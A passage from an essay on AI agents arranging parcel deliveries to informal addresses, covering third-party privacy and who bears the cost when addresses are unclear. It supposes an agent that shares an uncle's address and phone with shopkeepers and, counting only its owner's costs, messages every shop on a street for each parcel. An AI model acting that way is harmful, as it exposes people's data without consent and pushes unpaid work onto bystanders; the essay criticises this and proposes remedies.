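The parcel is a harder case because the address belongs to someone who never installed the agent. Grantham-Philips quotes Veronica Rivera of Georgia Tech, who notes that an agent reading a user's messages also reads what friends and family sent, even if they never agreed to it. The customer can authorise the delivery, but she has less right to let the agent share her uncle's address and phone number with shopkeepers, and nobody can take those details back. The courier company needs them to deliver the parcel, but a resident needs to hear only the question about the tree.

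### Who pays when the agent doesn't know

In the Muse case, the buyer lost an evening trip and Robb got the bad rating, though neither had chosen the wording of the permission prompt. Unresolved addresses can similarly shift work onto people who didn't make the decision. When the courier company sends the van out with a vague address, it saves a dispatcher's time, but the driver has to search for the place.

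How much the driver loses depends on how they are paid. A driver on an hourly wage is paid for the time spent searching, but one who earns a fixed amount per parcel is not, and so has a reason to give up early or leave the box at the wrong gate. Couriers at the same delivery centre can also travel very different distances, such as 22 and 104 kilometres in an example from Bhattacharya and colleagues. If the company also gives the hardest addresses to the courier who knows the area best, that courier ends up with the slowest round.

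Residents usually get nothing for giving directions. If twenty drivers a day ask at the shop on the corner by the fig tree, and each takes two minutes, the shopkeeper spends 40 unpaid minutes a day helping them. Drivers have to stop and walk in, which discourages unnecessary questions, but an agent can message every shop on the street with very little effort or expense for its owner. Under an expected-cost rule that counts only the owner's costs, the agent would do so for every parcel.

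Charging the sender for the residents' time would correct that, and a shop could agree to answer questions for a fee, as some already do for holding parcels. A surcharge on informal addresses would be a bad way to fund these payments, because it would fall on people who already have to take calls from lost drivers. Asking less often would be cheaper. Once the shopkeeper has shown one driver where the tree stood, the company can save that corner under the name people use, without recording anything about the uncle, and the next driver won't need to stop.
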